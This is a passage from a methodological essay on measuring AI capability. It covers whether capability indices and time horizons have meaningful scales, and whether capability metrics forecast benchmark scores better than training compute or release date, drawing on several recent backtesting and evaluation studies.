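|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | | 16 minutes | |
| 1 | 2.55 | 0.55 | 2.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 2 | 3.10 | 0.55 | 16 hours | 14 hours |
| 3 | 3.65 | 0.55 | 121 hours | 105 hours |

A graph of the second column is a straight line and a graph of the fourth is a steep exponential, although both describe the same models. Each year, the capability score rises by 0.55 and the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. Epoch AI gives a similar conversion for the published index, on which 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling when the index launched.

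So "AI is improving steadily" and "AI is improving exponentially" can both be fair descriptions of the same data, depending on the scale. Treating the numbers as amounts of capability leads to odd results. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. In minutes, that step is larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. On the index, the same step is 5 points, compared with 24 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

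### Where the equal steps come from

That comparison is from Lewis (2026), who wrote *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* as a contractor with Forethought. His argument depends on the difference between ordinal and interval scales. An ordinal scale only puts things in order, as the places in a race do. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C. Claims that AI progress is accelerating, or that one release was a bigger advance than another, require an interval scale. Lewis argues that scores support the order of models but that the intervals between them come from the link function.

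Suppose three models score 50%, 90% and 99% on the same benchmark. To find the distance between them, the analyst applies the inverse of the link function to each score. The logistic curve gives log-odds of 0, 2.20 and 4.60. The cumulative normal curve is an equally respectable choice, and it gives 0, 1.28 and 2.33.

| Link function | Step from 50% to 90% | Step from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.20 | 2.40 |
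| Normal | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| Straight line | 0.40 | 0.09 |

If the models came out a year apart, an analyst using a logistic curve would report that progress had sped up by 9%, while one using a normal curve would report that it had slowed by 18%, even though they would agree on the scores and on which model is best.

Data can sometimes show which curve is right. The people who maintain chess ratings switched from the normal curve to the logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmark results can't settle the choice in the same way because they are too noisy near 0 and 100%, where the curves differ most. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, the two fitted almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868.

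Lewis considers the choice between such curves a fairly minor problem, because it mostly affects the fine detail. He has a more serious objection to the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, apart from its position and slope. The index needs this assumption to have intervals at all. Suppose instead that each benchmark b may have its own rising curve, so that score = S_b(C). Take any increasing function f, relabel every capability as C* = f(C), and redraw the curves as

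S_b*(C*) = S_b(f⁻¹(C*))

Replacing the capability score C with C* = f(C), and adjusting each benchmark's curve to match, leaves every predicted score unchanged. If f is the exponential function, a linear trend in C becomes an exponential trend in C*, and no benchmark result could show which version is correct. If all the curves must be logistic, the only relabelling that works is C* = mC + n, which changes only the unit and the zero.

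A shared shape is a strong requirement, because it means that on every benchmark, a rise from 50% to 73% takes as much extra capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. A benchmark with many routine questions and a few nearly impossible ones would break this rule.

Time horizons have a natural zero and a natural unit, but equal ratios of human time need not be equal steps for an AI system. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By the formula that links horizon to capability, the leading models passed through most of this easy range between GPT-4 and o1. Fithian's measure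 of difficulty comes from item response theory, so it also relies on a link function.

The exponential trend may also come from measuring tasks in human time. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task, and that a less able person takes longer by a constant multiple. Steady gains in ability would then appear as exponential gains in horizon, whatever was being tested. METR found that its own engineers did tasks from their daily work about ten times faster than outside testers did. This fits Lewis's account, although the engineers' familiarity with the code could explain much of the gap.

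### What order alone can support

One reader of Lewis's post replied that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees with him. They do publish many warnings, but Epoch AI still describes the index as linear, meaning that a 10-point increase should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It adds that other things people care about do not necessarily change linearly with index points.

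Another reader replied that linear progress on the index and exponential progress in horizons are the same thing in different units. This is mathematically correct, and Lewis says much the same about the two graphs, but it doesn't show which unit, if either, is proportional to what people mean by capability.

The most useful reply compared AI with temperature. Two kinds of thermometer can each seem linear yet disagree everywhere except at the two points where their makers set them to match. Scientists developed a good scale through long work on both theory and instruments. Meanwhile, engineers used the scales they had and checked whether the readings predicted the outcomes that mattered to them. On this view, a capability scale can be useful without being true. Lewis uses the same history, but he thinks AI has further to go because it has few fixed points comparable to freezing and boiling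 for checking a scale. He concedes that capability is closer to linear in the index than in, say, its 250th power.

Even if a scale only puts models in order, analysts can use it to tell which of two models is better, if the gap is larger than the noise, and to measure how long one group of developers takes to catch up with another. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, and the first Chinese model in Epoch AI's data to score above it was GLM-5.1, on April 7, 2026. That eight-month lag would be the same on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. The true date may be a little later, because the lower end of GLM-5.1's uncertainty interval is just below GPT-5's score.

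Stretching the scale also leaves the compute-equivalent gain unchanged, at least when both methods have actually reached the same performance, because the gain depends only on when two models are equally good. The same applies to the fall in compute or price at a fixed score. The estimate of 6 times a year that Ho and colleagues built on their index is more sensitive to stretching, because it assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

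The order of models doesn't show how large each advance was. By Ho and colleagues' method, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many people had found the later step less impressive. The order is the same in either case, so it can't settle the disagreement. Analysts also can't measure the speed of progress by counting places in the ranking. The ranking and the index have a correlation of about 0.97, but a company that released one improvement in 100 small steps would climb 100 places instead of one.

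Forecasts also need more than a ranking, because a ranking of existing models has no positions above the best one. Forecasters have to choose a scale on which the past trend looks simple and assume that it will stay simple. They can test that assumption against later results, and passing that test is a better reason to trust a scale than its name or units.

### One dimension or several

Everything so far assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. The main evidence for this is that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, as people do on different mental tests. Benchmark scores also correlate with time horizons, which METR measures separately. This supports a general factor too, though many of METR's tasks test similar technical skills to many of the benchmarks.

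Greg Burnham looked for further dimensions in a 2025 analysis that Ho and colleagues discuss. He applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models, to essentially the same data. Two components explained most of the variation. The first was roughly the capability that the index measures. Models with a high value on the second were good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Claude models often had this profile. If such a component exists, we would expect the exceptions on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench.

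A second dimension of ability weakens even the claim that scores put models in order. In an invented example, one model has an ability of 6 in coding and 4 in mathematics, and another has 4 and 6. They tie if the two skills count equally. If coding counts three times as much, the first model leads by 5.5 to 4.5, and if mathematics does, the second leads by the same margin. The order here depends on which tests are included, not on a link function. For models as close together as the leaders of July 2026, the choice of tests could easily change which is first.

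The weights in the real index are partly accidental. Ho and colleagues fitted average scores for whole benchmarks, not answers to individual questions, so splitting one coding benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. They used averages because many developers don't publish results for each question. The mix of tests has also shifted towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Models strong in these areas would score higher on the index even if their advantage hadn't grown, and Lewis thinks this may have exaggerated recent progress.

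More dimensions would describe models better, but each needs its own data. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. A model needs only two benchmark results between 5% and 95% to get a score in one of these areas, so a single unusual result can change the score a lot. An area index is still a better starting point than the general score for a question about one kind of work, provided its benchmarks resemble that work.

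## Testing whether a metric predicts better than compute

Forecasters already have two simple predictors of how good a new model will be, its training compute and its release date. A capability index or an efficiency estimate is worth adding only if it makes forecasts more accurate. Researchers can check this with a backtest, which applies a forecasting method to past data using only what people knew before the forecast date.

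### What a fair test needs

The tester has to state what the method should predict. The target could be the score of one planned model, the highest score any model will have reached by next January, or the highest score anyone can reach with 10²⁴ FLOP. A method may predict one of these well and another badly. Release date, for example, is a poor predictor of an ordinary model's score, because developers release weak and strong models in the same week.

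A fair test also has to hide whole model families and every model released after the forecast date. Hiding a random tenth of the data makes the test too easy, because most of the hidden models will have close relatives among the rest. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, used versions of the two smaller Llama 2 models to fit a formula for scores on arithmetic, common sense and translation, then predicted the scores of five other models. The errors averaged 1.9 percentage points for the largest Llama 2, which was trained with more than five times as much compute as any model in the fit. They averaged 6.8 points for the four models from Google and Alibaba, and one of those predictions missed by 26 points. The test has to hide later models because a curve fitted to all years already includes the effect of later methods.

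Hiding results is harder when the forecaster is a language model, because it may have been trained on them. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 estimate how AI systems would do on various benchmarks. On eight benchmarks released after its training data ended, the model's estimates when it was shown no sample questions ranked the systems little better than sorting them by release date did.

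The test should therefore include release date as a baseline alongside training compute. For leading models, release date reflects both growing compute and improving methods, and unlike compute, it is always public. A metric that predicts capability better than compute but worse than release date doesn't add much.

Finally, the test should score a method's uncertainty estimates as well as its error. If a method gives 80% intervals, about 80% of the outcomes should fall inside them, and among methods that meet this standard, the one with the narrowest intervals is best. Few of the studies below do this, and most report only the average error.

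### A close fit can forecast badly

A close fit to existing models isn't enough to support a metric, though researchers often offer it as evidence. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) show why in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, fitted four formulas to the benchmark scores of the smaller runs, and used them to predict the scores of larger ones. The table gives averages over their benchmarks.

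| Method | Fit to the known runs (R²) | Error on the larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in compute | 0.986 | 1.5 points |
| Power law with a bend in it | 0.993 | 2.0 points |
| Compute to loss, then a straight line to the score | 0.943 | 4.4 points |
| Compute to loss, then an S-curve to the score | 0.974 | 4.7 points |

The formula with a bend has six adjustable constants, compared with two for the plain power law. The extra constants let it follow the known runs more closely, including their noise, but its predictions were worse on average. The S-curve also fitted better than the straight line without predicting better. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors of both two-step methods to mistakes in predicting the loss, which carry over and compound when predicting the score.

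### Predictions that need the new model's own scores

Many metrics can be calculated only after a model has been tested. For example, Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index from a model's benchmark results. Such a metric can help predict a finished model's scores on other tests, but it isn't yet available when a developer is deciding whether to pay for a training run.

Knowing a few of a new model's scores makes its other scores much easier to predict. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports a test in which a forecaster predicted a new model's scores from data on older models and one, five or ten of the new model's own scores. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, the median error was 12.0 points with one score, 7.2 with five and 3.7 with ten. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it was 7.3, 3.3 and 2.4. The older models were the same in each case, so all of the improvement came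 from the new model's own scores, which weren't available before the model existed.

Comparing such a method with training compute therefore slightly favors the method. If it predicts better, this shows that test results predict other test results better than the size of the training run does, which few people would doubt. It would be more surprising if the method predicted better using only what a forecaster could know in advance.

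### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto developed the best-known method of this kind in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and applied principal component analysis, the method that Burnham later used to find "Claudiness". The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmark scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second mostly reflects mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming.

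The method assumes two relationships. For a model in family f, with training compute C and component scores S,

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

and for a new task,

log-odds of score = βS + α

In the first equation, θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently a family turns compute into capability, so each family has its own values. In the second, β and α describe the task and are the same for all families. Within most families, the first component rose linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9). This lets Ruan and colleagues fit one curve for a new task to dozens of models from different developers, rather than to the three to five models of a single family, as in an ordinary scaling law.

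They also convert capability back into compute by estimating how many FLOP a Llama 2 model would have needed to do as well. This is a form of effective compute, with Llama 2 as the reference recipe. Because β and α differ between tasks, a model can have a different effective compute for each task. A model trained mainly on code might have far more effective compute on programming than on general knowledge.

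For the main test, they fitted the method to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and used it to predict the performance of the other 30. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, where earlier researchers had seen performance jump suddenly as models grew. With many more models, the jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves. The components accurately predicted the stronger models' performance from that of the weaker ones, and training compute was a much worse predictor.

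Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, before the next models existed, and promised to report how well the predictions turned out, which is rare in this literature. By September, 20 new models had come out, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well. This rules out the worry that the researchers had adjusted the method until it suited the hidden models.

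The comparison with compute has several limitations. The main test held out large models but not whole families, so the fit included the smallest Llama 2 model and the test included the larger Llama 2 models. The compute baseline used one curve for all families, with no information about which were trained mostly on code. The components contained some of that information because they include a programming score. The most important limitation is that the method needs the new model's benchmark results. Without them, a forecaster has to estimate S from compute, using θ_f and ν_f from smaller models in the family, and the method becomes another compute forecast. For a new family, nobody knows ν_f in advance, and a change in ν_f between generations is the kind of improvement that measures of algorithmic progress are meant to capture.

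The results for agents, programs in which a model acts over many steps, rest on even less evidence. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks and Claude 2's score on one, using results from much weaker models. But these are only three predictions for two models, and they could not be compared with forecasts based on compute because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the models' training compute.

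### Separating size from capability

The first principal component may be little more than a measure of model size. Kearns (2025) makes this objection in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, and proposes an alternative called the structured capabilities model. In it, a language model's size influences several underlying capabilities, which produce the benchmark scores, with random error at each step. Principal component analysis doesn't model measurement error separately, so its components can reflect quirks of the particular tests used.

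Kearns compared the methods on 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 subtasks of a reasoning benchmark. For each subtask, he estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on that subtask to learn how its scores depend on those capabilities, and predicted the top 20%. The errors below are mean squared errors on a transformed scale, not percentage points.

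| Method | Error on the top 20% | Error without "temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Number of parameters alone | 3.561 | 2.35 |

Both capability methods predicted much better than size alone, but the gap between them is not convincing. Kearns reports no statistically significant difference (p = 0.637). A paired test is more suitable because both methods predict the same 19 subtasks, but on his published errors it still gives a p of about 0.18. About 70% of the gap comes from one subtask, "temporal sequences", as the last column shows.

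The test also doesn't show whether the method can predict later models from earlier ones, because the hidden scores belong to the strongest models rather than the latest. A leaderboard like this one also contains many slightly different versions of the same base model, so some versions will have hidden scores while others have visible ones. The baseline is parameter count, which is a worse measure than compute because it ignores how much text a model was trained on. The thesis is good evidence that a few capability scores are more informative than a model's size, but not that they would have helped anyone forecast the next year's models.

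### Six methods tested over time

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the fair test. It directly compares compute and release date as predictors of how the best models will perform, rather than average ones. Two of its six methods predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, using an S-curve. The other four use a straight line to predict a measure of general capability, then predict the score from that measure. The measure is either the first principal component or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a chess-style rating based on people choosing the better of two models' answers.

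To make the comparison with compute fair, Pimpale and colleagues adjusted the compute figures for models trained on more text than is efficient for their size. They used the Chinchilla formula to find the least compute that would have given the same loss.

They sorted 38 models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for leading models on six benchmarks, in percentage points. This measure gives extra weight to large errors.

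| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method extended the trend in the principal component to a new model's release date, then made its prediction from the projected value. Its error was 31% lower than that of the direct compute forecast. This is a real forecast because it doesn't need the new model's scores. Predicting directly from the date was slightly less accurate than predicting from compute, so the advantage came from combining the date with a capability measure.

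The ranking changes when the measures are used to predict every model instead of only the leading ones. Pimpale and colleagues also tested each measure on all the models in the later groups, assuming that the new model's value on that measure was known. The typical error was 6.8 points for the principal component, 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for date. So compute predicted an ordinary model's performance better than date did, and capability measures, once they were available, predicted it better than both.

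These differences rest on very few models, because leading models are rare by definition. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest contains almost no evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead. The two columns may also cover somewhat different models, because Pimpale and colleagues define a leading model as one that no model with less compute had beaten when the input is compute, and as one that no earlier model had beaten when the input is release date. The errors are noisy, so the gap between 8.2 and 11.9 is suggestive but could shrink or disappear in a larger sample.

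### What happened to the 2025 forecasts

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues then forecast future scores on three agent benchmarks. They predicted Elo from release date and then score from Elo, because Elo ratings were available for nearly all the leading models and training compute was not. They made a low forecast for models run in a simple program and a high one for models run in the best published programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with their simple program and 62% with the best public one.

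| Benchmark | Low forecast for January 2026 | High forecast for January 2026 | Strong result expected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | none | 1.0, the human expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

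The dates in the last column belong to the high forecasts, except for RE-Bench.

By the end of 2025, the best scores developers had reported on SWE-bench Verified were a little above 80%, including 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November. The high forecast was therefore about six points too high, less than the method's typical error of 9.5 points in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, because their trend came almost entirely from models that did not reason at length before answering. But their curve assumed a perfect score was possible, so any faulty problems in the benchmark would have biased the forecast upward.

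The other two benchmarks are harder to check, because scores depend heavily on how many attempts or how much time the agent gets. The RE-Bench interval honestly reflects the forecast's uncertainty, but it is nearly eight years wide, so hardly any outcome could count against it. Even a correct forecast for SWE-bench Verified would not show that the method predicts better than compute, since nobody could make a compute-based forecast for comparison without knowing the training compute of the leading models.

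### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Compute predicts loss better than it predicts benchmark scores, partly because of how benchmarks are scored. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens with multiple-choice questions. The testing program compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers and counts the most probable one as its choice, so the score depends on the probabilities of particular wrong answers as well as the right one.

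An invented question with four possible answers shows the effect:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Wrong answer 3 | Right answer's share of the four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 50% | correct |
| Larger model | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 40% | incorrect |

The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability that the smaller model does, as a scaling law might predict, but it gets the question wrong because the probability of one plausible wrong answer has risen even more.

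Schaeffer and colleagues used five families of models to calculate, for each test question, the correlation between a model's training compute and its result. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the result was the raw probability of the right answer. When they instead used its share of the total probability of the listed answers, the proportion of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. It fell further when they marked each answer simply as right or wrong. The Brier score, a smoother measure that uses all the listed probabilities, didn't restore the correlation. The probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together with compute, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

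They argue that averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another can change the result on a question or leave it the same, and there is no reason for these changes to cancel out. So the average probability of the right answer doesn't determine the average score. But a correlation measured on single questions doesn't forecast the average score on the whole benchmark, which could still follow a regular curve.

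In the Apple experiments, it did. Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and then fitted

−log(score) = A/C^α

with a separate A and α for each benchmark. For example, if a model scores 50% and α is 0.2, then with 6.7 times as much compute it should score 62%. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much. On ARC-Challenge, the benchmark on which Schaeffer and colleagues had found such weak correlations, the error was 0.7 points. Over all 12 benchmarks it was 1.5 or 2.0 points on average, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

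The two papers are compatible, because the result on one question can be erratic while the average over a thousand rises smoothly, at least when only scale changes. In the main Apple test, every model had the same design, the same mix of training text and the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores are mostly noise. Each curve holds for one recipe and one mix of data. When they trained on C4's web text instead, the models' results on code and mathematics fell to chance level, although compute still predicted several general benchmarks well.

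The range is also short. Compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year, so a factor of 6.7 is roughly 14 months of growth. Longer predictions are sometimes possible. Krajewski and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems, which extrapolated from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI, unlike an outside forecaster, controlled the training recipe.

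### Predicting what is attainable

A forecaster who can't predict a particular model's score may still be able to predict the limit of what developers can achieve with a given compute budget. Zhang and colleagues estimated this limit as the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed, after whatever post-training their developers chose. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimate is 83% on a test of following instructions and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

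They fitted boundaries to the models of one period, usually three months long, and tested them on the models of the next. They measured calibration error, which is the gap between 98% and the share of new models that fell below the boundary, and pinball loss, which also depends on how far each model was from the boundary. At the 98% setting, a model one point above the boundary adds 49 times as much to the pinball loss as a model one point below it.

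| Boundary | Calibration error on the next period | Pinball loss on the next period |
|---|---|---|
| One constant, ignoring compute | 3.6 points | 0.0062 |
| Flexible rising curve in compute | 2.4 points | 0.0049 |
| S-curve in compute | 2.2 points | 0.0049 |

Zhang and colleagues tested compute itself as the metric. A forecast that used compute was modestly more accurate than one that ignored it, but the study has no release-date baseline. They also scored only new models whose compute fell within the range covered by the earlier period, so they didn't test whether the forecast extrapolates to larger training runs.

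After the leaderboard that supplied most of their data closed in March 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 further models released up to March 2026. Nearly all stayed below the old boundaries, except on hard mathematics problems. The estimated limit on those problems for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 15% to 52%. Extra compute explains part of both increases, because developers had begun to train models of this size on much more text. But the boundary for mathematics also moved at constant compute, so a forecaster who relied on compute alone would have badly underestimated small models in mathematics.

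### The targets on which other metrics beat compute

Capability measures have clearly predicted better than compute on one target, the remaining scores of a model that somebody has already partly tested. Their advantage is large, and it held for four months of new models in the preregistered test. However, a forecaster has to wait until the model exists to use them.

The evidence weakly favors using the trend in capability over time to forecast the best scores at a future date, and only over periods of months. Pimpale and colleagues' one checkable forecast, about a year ahead, came within six or seven points. When a developer keeps the recipe and the data fixed, nothing in these studies predicts better than compute, and adding an intermediate step made the forecasts worse. None of these studies backtested a forecast of two years or more.

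None of them tested effective compute either, although it is the obvious candidate because it combines the two baselines, compute and date, using the rate of algorithmic progress. Pimpale and colleagues tried compute and date separately but not together. A backtest would estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from the models available at some date, then check whether effective compute predicts the capabilities of later models better than compute or date alone. For leading models, the backtest would probably find little difference as long as compute and date keep rising together. It would be more useful on models trained with far more or far less compute than is typical for their date, which are also the cases that matter for forecasting what happens if compute growth slows.

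## What an evaluation needs before it can predict

Capability measures predict the remaining scores of a partly tested model well, but the evidence that they predict anything else is weak. Part of the difficulty lies in the tests themselves. A benchmark score records how one model did on one set of questions, and any prediction from it needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as

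M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the assumptions, and I is the conclusion someone wants to draw. The least ambitious conclusion is that a model will do about as well on new questions of the same kind. For this it is enough that the test questions are independent of the model, that they are random draws from one population, and that there are plenty of them. Forecasters want more. They want to know how a model will do on different work, or how next year's model will do, and random sampling of questions supports neither.

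### A defined ability

A test's designers must define the ability they want to measure before anyone can say which other tasks the score should predict. The degree to which the test measures that ability is its construct validity, and many designers pay it little attention. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

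In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) checked whether 20 benchmarks measure what their designers claim. They rated how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, each on a scale from 0 to 5. A benchmark counted as sensitive to an ability if its questions' ratings for that ability had an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1, meaning it included both easy and hard questions. It counted as specific if every demand it was not supposed to test averaged below 2.

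No benchmark did well on both counts. By their figures, only five of the 20 were sensitive to even one of the abilities they were supposed to measure. TimeQA was meant to test reasoning about the timing of events, but the only demand that met the standard was everyday knowledge. For MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, it was attention, the ability to find the relevant details in a text. A model could therefore improve on MedCalcBench by getting better at reading patient notes. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and slightly different ones would change some of these results. MedCalcBench's average for attention, for example, is exactly 2.0.

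### Questions with known demands

A percentage score depends on how hard the questions are. Zhou and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on benchmarks that are all supposed to measure reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems; 61.8% and 13.3% on the easy and hard halves of the olympiad test OlymMATH; and 59.1% on the science test GPQA. No one could have predicted the other scores from just one of them.

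Their remedy is to measure questions and models on the same scales:

1. Write a rubric for each of the 18 demands, with example questions at every level. Eleven are general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are kinds of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need for it.
2. Have a language model, GPT-4o, apply the rubrics to every question. With 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, this produced 289,944 ratings.
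3. Give the questions to the model under test. For each demand and each level, take only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher, and calculate the share the model gets right.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve to these shares. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

The 18 abilities make up the model's profile. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that curve. If someone copied the 699 level-5 questions into the test 500 times, the percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the model would still answer the same share of level-5 questions correctly.

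The table compares the distilled DeepSeek model's profile with a typical GSM8K question and with an invented harder one.

| Demand | Model's ability | Typical GSM8K question | Invented harder question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1 | 4 |
| Inductive reasoning | 4.2 | 0 | 4 |

The model's abilities are far above what the GSM8K question demands, so it should succeed. Zhou and colleagues point out that it would do almost as well with a quantitative ability of 3, but much worse with 1. The harder question demands more quantitative reasoning than the model has, and its demands on the other two abilities are only slightly below the model's levels. The profile also helps explain the GPQA score, because GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy half of OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge.

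The profile doesn't determine an exact probability of success on the harder question, because it doesn't include how the demands combine. If each curve is logistic with a slope of 1, the chances of meeting the three demands are 38%, 57% and 55%. The model then succeeds 38% of the time if the greatest shortfall alone decides the result, but 12% of the time if it has to meet all three demands and can fail each independently.

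### Predicting single questions

For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a statistical predictor, to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and a nineteenth number, which measures how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question instead. One was a random forest based on the average of numerical codes for the words, and the other was a small Llama model that they fine-tuned for the purpose.

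They scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, as does using a model's average accuracy as the forecast for every question.

On new questions from familiar tasks, the ratings scored 0.84, about the same as the fine-tuned Llama. On tasks held out entirely, the ratings scored 0.81, the Llama 0.79 and the word codes 0.74. On whole benchmarks held out of training, the ratings fell to 0.75, and the other two fell much further. The predicted probabilities were also accurate, differing from the actual success rates by an average of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks.

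The advantage over the fine-tuned Llama on new tasks is small, although the ratings take far less computation to use once they exist. Training took about four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with around 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama. The result on new benchmarks is better evidence for the method, because a predictor based on text should fail there if it has only learned the style of particular tests. Even on those benchmarks, an AUROC of 0.75 means the predictor wrongly orders a quarter of the pairs made up of one success and one failure.

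Like other capability measures, an ability profile requires the model's own results, in this case on thousands of questions, so it can't predict the performance of a model that nobody has trained yet. Zhou and colleagues plotted abilities against model size and found that the largest models in two families gained little over the next largest, but they did not test forecasts of later models.

### How far to trust ratings made by a model

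In this study, GPT-4o rated the demands, helped to remove bad questions, graded answers together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was one of the 15 models tested. It was also the most predictable of them, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. That result could be partly circular if GPT-4o gives high ratings to the kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Replacing its ratings with DeepSeek-V3's gave similar predictive power, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o being the rater. However, two language models trained on similar text may make the same misjudgements.

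Five of the paper's authors checked a sample of 900 ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, slightly above the 0.83 they had reached among themselves before discussing their differences. This shows that the rubrics are clear enough to apply consistently, but the levels may still be unevenly spaced, and level 4 in one ability may be more demanding than level 4 in another.

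Zhou and colleagues intended the levels to be comparable. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to answer a question at level l, or one in 10 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 4. But they never calibrated the levels on people, and one of their examples seems to break the rule. In the Sally–Anne test, a child has to work out where someone will look for a marble that was moved in their absence. Most five-year-olds pass it, but Zhou and colleagues suggest it may be level 4 in understanding other minds.

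The questions were also unusually clean. The researchers started with 21,996 and removed more than a quarter, mostly because GPT-4o had flagged them as flawed or because the two graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. This filtering is sensible when testing a method, but real work includes many ambiguous requests, and predictions will probably be worse on those.

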